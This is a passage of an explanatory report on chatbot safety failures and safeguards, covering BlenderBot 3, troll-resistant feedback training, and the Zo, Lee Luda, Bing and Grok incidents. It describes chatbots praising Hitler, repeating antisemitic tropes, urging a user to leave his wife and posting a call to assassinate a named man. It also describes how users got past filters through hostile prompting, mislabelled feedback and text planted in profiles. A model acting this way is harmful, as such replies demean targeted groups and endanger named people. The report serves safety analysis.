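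ADL designed the index around ordinary users, not attackers, and says that newer versions may give different results. The index complements red-teaming because it shows how a model responds to plain requests, but it can't show how long a model would withstand an attack by 4chan users.

In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, researchers for ADL's *Lost in Translation* asked GPT-5, Gemini 3-Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 eight questions about the war, in English and in Persian. They repeated each question ten times. All four models rejected antisemitic ideas less clearly in Persian. When a question described American behaviour with a word meaning "Jewlike", Gemini called the word antisemitic in English but mostly discussed national interests and strategy in Persian.

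Grok firmly denied in English that President Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", but one of its Persian answers said only that he was not one "in the strictest sense". The researchers think that Persian training text contains less material that identifies and rejects antisemitism, and that the insulting word is so common in everyday Persian that a model treats it as ordinary.

This is useful evidence of a gap, but it does not show how large the gap is. The report gives no failure rates, and asking eight questions ten times each tests far less than asking 80 different questions. The report also counts 800 responses, but eight questions, ten repetitions, four models and two languages make 640. The researchers read the Persian answers in a machine translation by another Gemini model, and a native speaker checked only 20 responses. Some of the hedging may come from the translation softening the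 answers, but this is less likely to explain why Gemini failed to object to the word at all.

ADL also acknowledges that it applied a Western framework to what counts as antisemitic, although Iranian Persian speakers reviewed the questions and findings. Some of the differences it reports make the Persian answers less useful without making them toxic. ChatGPT gave almost 300 links in its English answers and none in Persian, and several models' Persian answers seemed not to reflect that the war had begun. To find out whether a chatbot is safe in Persian, a developer would need many more questions, written by Persian speakers, and judges who read the original replies.

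## Releasing a chatbot and learning from its users: BlenderBot 3

Tests before release cover only the messages that testers think of, so some developers put an unfinished chatbot online and study what the public does with it. Meta did this on 5 August 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot open to adults in the United States. The release was the closest thing to a field test of the published safeguards, because the laboratory that had collected the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) conversations and compared ways of using them was now applying its own methods in public.

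### From the user's message to the reply

Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, describe how the system handled each message:

1. A safety classifier and a list of forbidden words checked the user's message. If either flagged it, the bot changed the subject. Separate checks looked for self-harm and medical subjects such as covid, for which the team had written special replies.
2. The language model decided whether to search the web and whether to consult its memory, a set of short notes from the conversation such as "I have a black cat".
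3. For a search, the model wrote a query, sent it to the search engine Mojeek and copied out a relevant passage from the results.
4. The model drafted a reply from the conversation and whatever it had found.
5. The classifier and the word list checked the draft, and the bot changed the subject if either flagged it.
6. The user could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, the user chose a reason, such as "Rude / Inappropriate", and the bot apologised.

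Users could also click on a reply to see the search query and the passage it was based on. The safety checks covered the user's message and the bot's draft reply, so the filter could detect a bigoted claim from a web page only if it appeared in the draft.

### Why the team chose a filter

BlenderBot 2 had used baked-in safety. For BlenderBot 3, Shuster and colleagues went back to a separate classifier because the laboratory's 2020 tests had found that approach safer and no less engaging. They also trained the new model on conversations in which a speaker recovers gracefully after saying something offensive.

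The model relied heavily on its filter. SafetyKit's tools flagged 27.8 per cent of its unfiltered replies to hostile attacks, against 16.1 per cent for the original BlenderBot. When the model answered bigoted remarks about social groups, a classifier flagged 42.6 per cent of its replies as offensive, against 6.5 per cent for the original. The new model did better than the original in friendly chat and with ordinary tweets, so its greater size and extra training had helped mainly where the risk was lowest.

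Before the launch, Meta ran a few advertisements to attract the first users. These users flagged about 15 of the largest model's 9,197 messages (0.16 per cent) as rude or inappropriate. But Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, that these early users were much less hostile than the people who came after the press coverage, and talked much less about divisive politics. A trial with little publicity can therefore be a poor guide to how a chatbot will perform once it is well known.

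### The first weekend

Journalists found offensive and false replies within days. Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) reported that the bot had told a Wall Street Journal reporter that Donald Trump was still president and "always will be". The bot also said it was "not implausible" that Jewish people controlled the economy, since they were "overrepresented among America's super rich". Cramer, a reporter for the Jewish news agency JTA, wrote that it had told a colleague a conspiracy theory about the Rothschild banking family. In other conversations, it approved of Joe Biden or supported Bernie Sanders. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the bot had asked one user for offensive jokes.

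BlenderBot 3 was not learning from its users while it talked to them. Shuster and colleagues planned to retrain it later on large batches of conversations, so one user's messages could not change what it told the next. The public therefore could not have corrupted it, although some coverage compared it with Tay and suggested that they had. Jeff Horwitz, the Wall Street Journal reporter, thought that users had bombarded it with messages for and against Trump, but those messages would not have changed its replies to other people. The false and antisemitic claims must have come from its earlier training, the web pages it found, or the conversation in progress. Out-of-date text could explain why the bot said Trump was still president, but it hardly explains the claim that he "always will be".

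Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the release in a note added to the launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She called the offensive replies "painful" to see but argued that public demonstrations were needed to make such systems robust enough for real products. Users had to be over 18, acknowledge that the bot might say untrue or offensive things, and promise not to provoke it on purpose.

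Some critics accepted her argument. Horwitz (2022) first called it irresponsible to train a chatbot on the open internet and on users' messages, but took this back because Meta was presenting a demonstration and not a product. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, also thought the defence fair, but warned that testing only in the United States could give later versions an American bias.

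Public testing gave Meta conversations that it could not have obtained by paying people to role-play. But finding the failures that made headlines did not take 70,000 conversations. Reporters got them by asking about politics and Jews, and the laboratory had known since 2020 that open questions on sensitive subjects drew out offensive replies better than swearing did. It had built a classifier to detect subjects such as politics and religion, but Shuster and colleagues do not list it among BlenderBot 3's safeguards. The classifier might have stopped some of these replies, but it would also have interrupted harmless conversations more often.

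### What 0.11 per cent means

Pineau reported that users had flagged 0.11 per cent of the bot's replies as inappropriate. Government Technology wrote that the figure was based on 260,000 conversations, but Meta's post says 260,000 bot messages, which means about 286 were flagged. The post does not make clear whether the 260,000 messages went to all participants or only to the quarter who gave feedback.

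Either way, the figure measures only how often users complained, and many more messages were inappropriate. Xu and colleagues paid people to judge a sample of messages from the demonstration's first three and a half months. Three people judged each message, and by majority vote 1.1 per cent of the bot's messages were inappropriate, while users had flagged about 0.1 per cent. At 1.1 per cent, about 2,900 of Pineau's 260,000 messages would have been inappropriate.

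Many flags were also doubtful, since the raters called 46 per cent of the flagged messages good. The raters' figures imply that about 30,000 of the 2.76 million bot messages from those months were inappropriate. Users correctly flagged at most about 1,500 of them, or one in 20.

Users were less likely to report an inappropriate reply in adversarial conversations than in other conversations. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations met this definition. The table compares the two groups.

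| | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages that raters found inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot's messages that raters found inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Bot's messages that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% |

The bot misbehaved four times as often in adversarial conversations, but users flagged it hardly any more often. People who are trying to get a chatbot to insult them have little reason to complain when it does, so a developer who monitors only the rate of complaints could miss an attack entirely.

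### How stereotypes get past the filter

Shuster and colleagues had trained the classifier on Wikipedia comments, on messages that workers wrote in 2019 to fool earlier classifiers, and on the BAD conversations. Much of this material is openly abusive. The statement that a group is "overrepresented among America's super rich" contains no insult or forbidden word, and the same statement about graduates of expensive universities would be harmless. To flag it, a classifier has to recognise an old conspiracy theory about Jewish control of money. The BAD conversations include some subtler examples, but probably too few to teach a classifier every stereotype. Nobody has published the scores that the filter gave to these replies, so this explanation is an inference.

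Checks for offensive language were even less likely to catch the false election claims, since "Trump is still president" is false without being rude. Meta said it had reduced offensive responses by 90 per cent, Bloomberg reported, but even if accurate, that figure does not measure false responses.

Xu and colleagues later retrained the filter with labelled messages from the demonstration, and its F1 score on that material rose from 51 to 98 per cent. The old score understates the filter's performance, because the failures in this data were all replies that it had let through. Retraining also made the filter worse at recognising some other disguised offences. Its F1 score fell from 86 to 79 per cent on the 2019 messages written to fool classifiers, and did not change on BAD.

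Even when the filter caught bigotry, the reply could be unsatisfying. A Cambridge researcher writing in The Conversation asked BlenderBot 3 to agree that black people were inferior. It replied that it didn't know about that and asked what the user did to relax. The researcher and a student had built a prototype that contradicts such remarks by fine-tuning a language model on a small set of replies to hate speech. The article gives examples of the prototype's answers but no failure rate.

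### Learning from users without copying them

To learn from the demonstration, Meta had to use feedback from the public, including many hostile people. Training in batches lets developers clean the data first and test the new model before releasing it. Shuster and colleagues wrote that a model trained on users' conversations must not go online until someone has studied how the training affected its safety.

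Cleaning the data is difficult because a troll can lie about what is offensive. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways of detecting such lies. They took messages that workers had labelled safe or unsafe, assigned about ten to each of about 20 imaginary users, and made half of them trolls who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time. They then trained a small safety classifier on the resulting data and tested it on correctly labelled messages.

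In the best method, the researchers divided the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others. They first discarded everything from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often. Then they discarded the remaining users' individual messages where the label and the prediction disagreed. An odd message is more suspicious if its author has mislabelled several others.

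The table gives the final classifier's error rates. In the last column, the trolls submitted only messages written to be hard to recognise as offensive, and labelled them all safe. Ju and colleagues call these users "gaslight trolls".

| Method | No trolls | Half are trolls who give wrong labels | Half are gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
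| Discard suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Discard both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Discard all wrong labels, using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

With ordinary trolls, discarding both suspicious users and suspicious messages cut the error from 31 to 12 per cent, close to the 8 per cent possible with perfect knowledge. Discarding users alone worked less well because it also removed the correct labels that these trolls sometimes gave. The combined method found 83 per cent of the wrong labels, but nearly half of the messages it discarded had correct labels.

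A gentler version gives each message a score that combines its own trustworthiness with its author's record:

score = α × (trust in this message) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other messages)

Trust is the probability that the predicting classifier gave to the user's label. Setting α to 0.5 gives equal weight to a message's trust and the average trust of the user's other messages. A message with a trust of 0.6 then scores 0.75 if the others average 0.9, but 0.4 if they average 0.2. The developer discards messages below a chosen score. Discarding them reduced the error to 15 per cent and did no harm when there were no trolls.

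All the methods in the table made things worse against gaslight trolls. The classifier had no correctly labelled examples of disguised hatred to learn from, so it could not reliably identify the users who called it safe. This is the most worrying result, because a chatbot that already misses polite antisemitism could learn from such users to treat it as acceptable. The methods also need enough honest users to train a useful classifier. In another test, when half of all labels were wrong, the error rate approached 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. A large group organising on a forum, as Tay's attackers did, could bring the share of wrong labels closer to half than scattered trolls could.

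The 12 per cent figure comes from simulated trolls and a classifier trained on only 200 messages, so it is not a failure rate for BlenderBot 3. The researchers also tried the gentler method on 527 real messages from the demonstration. It identified poor or hostile messages better than judging each message separately, which suggests that real trolls also offend repeatedly.

### BlenderBot 3x

People who used the demonstration agreed to share more than 353,000 conversations, with about 155,000 pieces of feedback. In 2023, Xu and colleagues used 227,637 of these conversations to develop an improved model, BlenderBot 3x.

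They first trained a reward model to predict whether people would call a message good or bad. Trained on 94,428 clicks from users, it was right 80.7 per cent of the time, and 82.0 per cent after the researchers removed users whose feedback looked unreliable. Trained on 22,928 judgments from paid workers, it was right 88.8 per cent of the time, and adding the cleaned clicks raised this only to 89.2 per cent. Clicks are free, but a developer who relies on them gives up a lot of accuracy. Paid workers disagreed with about a fifth of users' thumbs-up in adversarial conversations, compared with a twelfth in ordinary ones.

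The reward model then labelled the chatbot's past replies, and the researchers trained the chatbot to repeat the good ones. For the bad ones, they used a method called Cringe loss. At each word of a bad reply, it picks another word that the chatbot was likely to produce and adjusts the chatbot to make that word more likely than the original. By contrast, when they trained a smaller chatbot to imitate everything users had written, its replies got worse.

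Learning from the good and bad labels did not make that smaller, three-billion-parameter chatbot safer, so the researchers returned to baked-in safety and tried several versions of it. In this table, quality is the share of replies that the reward model judged good.

| Training of the smaller chatbot | Quality | Safe replies, friendly conversations | Safe replies, most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
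| Original | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Good and bad labels | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| The same, with unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| The same, with one prepared safe reply | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| The same, with varied safe replies | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| The same, with varied safe replies and a penalty for using them needlessly | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

Showing the chatbot unsafe replies as bad examples taught it what to avoid but not what to say instead, and it often became incoherent. When it was given a single prepared reply, it changed the subject far too often. The last version solved both problems by naming the sensitive topic in the reply and by treating such replies as mistakes when the conversation was harmless. This is a useful remedy for the excessive caution that baked-in safety had caused in 2020. But the 99.6 per cent figure is probably too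 high, because the same classifier chose the unsafe training examples and graded the results.

The researchers trained the full-size model with Cringe loss in three rounds and discarded liked replies from users who had written anything unsafe. Paid workers judged 94.4 per cent of the new model's replies good, up from 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3 to 0.4 per cent. Both models had the retrained filter, so the improvement over the system that Meta launched was probably larger.

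This result is weaker evidence of improved safety than it appears. The comparison used 213 conversations, so the fall in inappropriate replies depends on a few judgments. The researchers had also chosen conversations that were safe up to that point, although the demonstration's worst replies came disproportionately from hostile ones. In public use, the share of replies that users flagged as inappropriate fell from 0.15 to 0.07 per cent, but this was based on only 957 conversations, and users don't flag most failures. Xu and colleagues showed convincingly that users' conversations can make a chatbot better, but not how much safer the full-size model had become against hostile users.

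### After BlenderBot

BlenderBot 3 did not become a popular product. In January 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun said that BlenderBot had been boring "because it was made safe", according to Tiku (2023), in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. Meta's own tests give this only limited support. In 2020, people liked the bot about as well with a filter as without one. In the demonstration, raters found far fewer inappropriate replies than replies that were nonsensical or ignored the user, faults that make a chatbot dull with or without a filter.

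In late 2022, Meta also withdrew a demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science, after three days of criticism. Fortune (2023) linked the reception of BlenderBot 3 and Galactica to Meta's silence about adding such technology to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. The researchers released the BlenderBot conversations with the paid workers' judgments. Meta later turned to language models such as Llama Guard for filtering.

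Developers of later assistants have mostly combined real users' messages with more careful judges. For example, InstructGPT's contractors judged answers to prompts that users had sent to OpenAI, which fits the finding that paid judgments were more useful than clicks. Outsiders know much less about how feedback changes commercial chatbots. Xu and colleagues noted in 2023 that no publication explained in detail how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT and academic researchers had no access to the conversations behind such products. Because Meta published its data, anyone can calculate that BlenderBot 3's users reported at most one in 20 of its inappropriate replies, but outsiders can't do the same for a chatbot whose company keeps its conversations private.

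## Checking later public failures against these procedures

A developer who followed the published methods would screen the training data, filter users' messages and the chatbot's replies, train the model to answer well, retest the system after every change, and monitor what it posts. The companies behind the best-known failures since Tay took some of these steps. Outsiders often can't tell which ones, because they see the bad replies and the company's explanation but rarely the filter or the test results.

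### Zo, Lee Luda and Bing

Microsoft released Zo, Tay's successor, in December 2016 and designed it to avoid sensitive subjects. Its filter seemed to react to single words more than to what users meant. Quartz reported in 2018 that Zo replied sympathetically when a user mentioned being bullied, but refused to discuss religion when the user mentioned being bullied for being Muslim. The filter also let through some offensive replies, such as Zo telling a BuzzFeed reporter in 2017 that the Quran was "very violent". Microsoft closed Zo in 2019, and outsiders know little about how the company trained or tested it.

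Lee Luda failed mainly because of its data. The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched this chatbot, which had the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. About 750,000 people talked to it within three weeks. It told some of them that it hated lesbians, and it made demeaning remarks about other minorities. Scatter Lab had collected billions of private messages through its dating-advice apps, and Luda picked its replies from sentences that real people had sent to friends and partners. XiaoIce had worked similarly but used a screened database. Scatter Lab had tested Luda for months before launch and blocked certain keywords, but keyword blocking does little against prejudice expressed in ordinary words. The company withdrew the bot in January 2021, and the country's privacy regulator fined it that April.

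Scatter Lab relaunched Luda with better safeguards in October 2022, after testing the new version on smaller groups. A language model now wrote new sentences instead of reusing people's messages, a classifier checked for abuse in the context of the conversation, and users who kept abusing the bot could lose access. The relaunch caused no comparable scandal, but reporters also paid it less attention, so this is only modest evidence that the safeguards worked.

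Microsoft's Bing chatbot went wrong mostly in long conversations. The company released it to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Within ten days, the chatbot had urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife and compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler. A filter deleted some of its replies, but only after users had started reading them. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or draw it into a tone the company had not intended. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day.

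This limit helps only if the risk grows during a conversation. If every turn had the same 1 per cent chance of a hostile reply, a user who took all 50 turns would get at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

or about 39 per cent, however Microsoft divided the turns into sessions. Microsoft's diagnosis is plausible, because attacks on BlenderBot had also become more likely to succeed with each message. Tests that score one reply at a time would have missed the problem. Monitoring might have caught it, since a user of an earlier trial version had complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 that the bot was rude.

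### Grok's instructions before July 2025

Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, is more like Tay than these three bots are, because it posts its replies in public on the same network, now called X. Users call it by writing "@grok" in a post. *Asking Grok* (2026) dates its integration into X to 7 March 2025 and collected 452,045 of its replies from the next 83 days, or about 5,400 a day. The true number is probably higher because this was a sample. Typical requests included "Based on my posts, roast me". Because some users want Grok to insult them, xAI can't simply block all rude replies.

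xAI blamed two of Grok's public failures in early 2025 on unapproved changes to the system prompt. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

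On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a racist conspiracy theory, in replies on unrelated subjects. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt early that morning, and that the company had since restored the previous version.

Researchers tested part of this explanation by putting an instruction to treat the conspiracy theory as true in front of ordinary questions to Grok, according to State of Digital Publishing. Grok's answers about baseball statistics and about how often the television channel HBO had changed its name then included the propaganda. The experiment shows that such an instruction is enough to cause the behaviour, but it does not show who wrote xAI's instruction or what it said.

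In both February and May, users noticed the problem before xAI did. After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff watch for bad answers around the clock. These were sensible responses to an unapproved prompt change, but the July failure began with a change that xAI had approved.

### From the new instructions to the posts of 8 July

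Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was too progressive. In June, Grok stated that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), this was true, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that he announced a rewrite and asked X users for suggestions. He also wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. On Friday 4 July, he wrote that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

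Over that weekend, xAI added two instructions to Grok's published system prompt, according to a report by The Verge that PolitiFact quotes. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Neither instruction told Grok to produce hate speech. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) still described the result as a political slant.

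That Tuesday, when a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with Jewish people, Grok named Adolf Hitler and praised his decisiveness. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain. Neo-Nazi accounts got it to recommend a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape stories. It posted obscene attacks on Poland's prime minister in Polish. A Turkish court ordered a block on access to Grok after it posted insults about Turkey's president.

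Two members of the House of Representatives and 14 senators later wrote to Musk about the episode. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) states that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, but does not explain how the repetitions were counted.

By the afternoon, Grok had stopped answering in text. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction that day, and by the evening Grok's account had announced that the company was deleting inappropriate posts. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the same day. The company apologised late on Friday 11 July for Grok's "horrific behavior".

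### How old instructions changed Grok's replies, according to xAI

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of xAI's explanation. xAI blamed an update to code that runs before the language model starts generating text, not the model itself or the instruction the company had added over the weekend.

When a user calls Grok, software assembles the model's input, including the system prompt and the earlier posts in the thread. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update made this software add old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. They remained active until the company disabled Grok's replies at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, a little over 16 hours later.

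To find out which instructions had done the damage, xAI ran what it called ablations. In an ablation, an engineer removes one part of a system and checks whether the problem disappears. The company identified three instructions as the cause, here in paraphrase:

- tell it like it is, and don't be afraid to offend politically correct people;
- understand the tone, context and language of the post, and reflect them in the reply;
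- reply like a human, keep it engaging, and don't repeat information already in the post.

According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values". If a thread contained hate speech, Grok continued in the same spirit when it should have refused, which is the yea-sayer effect. The third instruction may have made this worse, because a bot that has to match the tone of a hateful thread without repeating its content must write new hateful text.

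The explanation fits well with the earlier experiments on personas and on the "hostile" label. But xAI did not publish its ablations, so outsiders cannot check how much each instruction contributed or whether the company tested its weekend changes in the same way.

### Did Grok raise the subject itself?

The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He pointed to a widely shared thread in which Grok introduced antisemitism although no earlier post was bigoted. Engadget also noted that some of Grok's replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted.

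One of the best-known threads, which NPR describes, supports the critics. A user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok named the owner of an X account that apparently had nothing to do with her, and accused that person of celebrating the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods. Although the user had not mentioned Jews, Grok then remarked on the account's Jewish surname: "Every damn time, as they say." Far-right users post this phrase to suggest that Jews are to blame for whatever has gone wrong.

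Grok probably still took some of its material from X. The account it named seems to have belonged to a troll who had posted cruel remarks about the floods, and Grok had apparently dealt with those posts in another thread. But Grok itself added the remark about the surname.

Musk's explanation that Grok was too compliant is incomplete, because in threads like this one nobody asked for the offensive remarks. xAI's longer explanation fits these threads better, since an instruction not to be afraid of giving offence could produce such remarks in any thread. However, xAI mostly described Grok as having gone too far in pleasing users or following their posts, which plays down the replies in which Grok escalated unprompted.

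The timing also casts doubt on xAI's explanation. On 6 July, more than a day before the faulty update, TechCrunch reported that Grok had been telling users about the influence of "Jewish executives" in Hollywood. The old instructions can't have caused those replies, but the ones xAI had just added to the published prompt could have.

Others suspected the model or its training data. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought xAI had probably begun using Grok 4 quietly, according to Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. xAI contradicted this in its statement, saying that the cause was independent of the language model and that no other service using its models had been affected. If true, this is strong evidence that a new model was not to blame, but only xAI has the data to check.

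Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because developers first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* argues that it is too simple to blame either Grok's eagerness to please or the hatred in its training data. Grok could have learned from its training data what far-right users say about Jewish surnames, but the changed instructions explain why it started repeating such claims in July.

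A New York Times analysis gives independent evidence that instructions alone could change Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts that xAI had given it at different times. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the 6 July prompt it blamed the left. By 11 July, its answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. A version for businesses, which runs without these instructions, answered about as neutrally as ChatGPT or Gemini.

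The Times measured political opinions, not toxicity, so its results don't show that the July prompt would have produced praise for Hitler. The most plausible account is that the weekend's instructions made Grok more likely to repeat stereotypes, and that the old instructions, added on Monday night, then led it to express open hatred. Confirming this would require xAI to publish the full text that Grok received before each disputed reply.

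### Filters, tests and monitoring in July

On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account wrote that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). This describes a filter on the bot's replies, a method Facebook researchers had tested in public five years earlier. xAI did not say whether this was its first such filter or a stronger version of an old one. In May, it had mentioned automated systems that caught some bad answers, but it did not describe those systems.

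Many classifiers would miss Grok's phrase "every damn time", because each of its words is harmless. But Grok also posted obscenities about a head of government and graphic stories about raping a real person, which even the classifiers of 2020 would mostly have flagged. These posts suggest that either no working filter checked Grok's public replies for such content, or xAI had set the threshold so high that the filter blocked little.

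There is more information about testing, but nearly all of it comes from xAI. The company said that it evaluates a new language model before connecting it to the bot, then tests the whole system, partly by red-teaming. These tests include trying the bot's system prompt with the various kinds of people who use X. This process is close to what the research recommends. But Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card and gave no details of the internal evaluations it said it had done.

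If xAI ran its tests before the July failure, there are several ways they could have missed it:

- xAI may have tested new models and prompts but not an update to the surrounding software.
- It may have tested the approved prompt without the old instructions that the software added later.
- It may have run the right test with too few hostile threads.
- It may have seen warning signs and released the update anyway.

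The first two seem most likely, because xAI traced the fault to code outside the model and the published prompt. They also explain why its promises from May did not help. Reviewing every change to the prompt does not stop software from adding instructions afterwards, and publishing the approved prompt does not reveal those instructions. A developer can prevent this by recording the complete text that the model receives and setting an alert for any unapproved instructions. Even a quick check of 60 replies could have exposed a frequent fault, but only if the replies had passed through the same software as the live bot.

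The U.S. Senate letter asked xAI whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any sign of antisemitism and, if so, why the company had gone ahead. It also asked what checks xAI had introduced after May. The company's apology, published ten days before the letter, does not address either question.

Monitoring worked too slowly. xAI says it noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but it left the bot running until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. A simple count of phrases could have given an earlier warning. The bot used one phrase more than 100 times in an hour, and at that rate an alarm set to go off after ten uses would have done so in about six minutes. Such an alarm can work without recognising a phrase as antisemitic, because it only has to detect a sudden rise in the phrase's use.

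After the failure, xAI deleted the old instructions and replayed the threads that had led to the worst replies. It also said it had added monitoring tools and new pre-release checks. Its statement does not mention testing the repaired system against new attacks.

### The same permission returns, and Grok 4 finds the old posts

The permission to be "politically incorrect" soon came back, on 15 July according to the Times. The Decoder found a similar permission in Grok 4's system prompt when xAI had only just removed it from Grok 3's, so the dates probably differ because the company used separate prompts for separate products. The revised wording required politically incorrect claims to have "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". Other new instructions told Grok to treat X users' views, as well as the media's, as biased, and allowed it to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer.

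Restoring this permission did not lead to a repeat of the events of 8 July, which fits xAI's claim that the old instructions caused most of the harm. This is weak evidence, because xAI had also announced a block on hate speech and rewritten other parts of the prompt.

Within days of its launch, Grok 4 was repeating the MechaHitler joke, but for a different reason. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so it searched the web when a user asked for one. It found a viral meme about the posts of 8 July and answered "MechaHitler".

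Grok 4 could produce toxic text without a bad instruction or a hostile user because, like BlenderBot 3, it could pick up bad material from a web page. Public failures add to the problem, since the chatbot can later find news reports and jokes about them.

xAI responded by adding another instruction, which told Grok not to trust outside sources and to avoid searching the web or X for questions about its own identity. It later added the words "even when asked". This probably dealt with the surname, but it covers only questions about Grok's identity. A search on any subject can return an offensive page, so the more general remedy is to test the bot on searches that return such pages and check its replies with those pages as context.

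### Offensive text from user profiles in 2026

In August 2026, Grok repeated Tay's original failure almost exactly. X users found they could write something in their own profiles and ask Grok to repeat it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). They used this to make it post a false accusation that Musk had committed a serious crime and a call for his assassination.

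IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reported that when users asked Grok what had happened, it replied that a "prompt-injection glitch" was the cause. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model processes, so that it follows them as if they came from its operator or user. The term fits only loosely, because the users openly asked for the text and the profile merely supplied it. Grok's answer is also poor evidence of the cause, because a chatbot has no special access to the software around it and generates an explanation in the same way as any other reply.

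The profile gave users a way around any check on their messages, because the request itself was only a harmless question about a profile. The reply contained an explicit call to kill a named person, which is among the easiest things for a classifier to recognise if it is applied to replies before they are sent.

It is unclear why xAI's block on hate speech did not stop the post. The company may have removed or loosened the block since July 2025, or the block may never have covered threats. Safety filters often treat hate and violence as separate categories, and a call to kill one businessman is violent without attacking a protected group. Developers therefore need separate rules against hate speech and threats, and should test both on text that the bot repeats.

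### The cases compared

The table marks each step as taken, missing, failed or unknown. "Failed" means the company took the step but it did not prevent the bad replies. The judgments about Grok rest largely on xAI's statements and on posts that users saved.

| Case | Data | Filter | Training | Testing after changes | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zo, 2016–2019 | Unknown | Failed: blocked harmless remarks and missed some offensive replies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
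| Lee Luda, 2020–2021 | Failed: reused private messages | Failed: relied on keywords | Unknown | Failed: trial before launch did not prevent the prejudiced replies | Taken late: withdrawal after public complaints |
| Lee Luda, from 2022 | Taken: new sentences instead of people's messages | Taken: considered the conversation | Unknown | Taken: trials with smaller groups | Taken: limits on abusive users |
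| Bing, February 2023 | Unknown | Failed: deleted some replies after users had seen them | Failed in long conversations | Failed: did not prevent problems in long conversations | Failed at first: early complaint; turn limit ten days after launch |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unknown | Missing or failed | Failed: changed prompt overrode it | Missing: change bypassed review | Failed: users noticed first |
| Grok, 8 July 2025 | Screening unknown | Missing or failed; block announced afterwards | Failed: instructions overrode it | Claimed by xAI; missing or failed for this update | Failed: bot stayed online for hours after staff noticed |
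| Grok 4, July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown for search results | Unknown | Claimed by xAI; failed on the surname question | Taken: new instructions within days |
| Grok, August 2026 | Unknown | Missing or failed for repeated text | Failed: bot repeated a threat | Unknown | Unknown |

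## Why available methods did not prevent the failures

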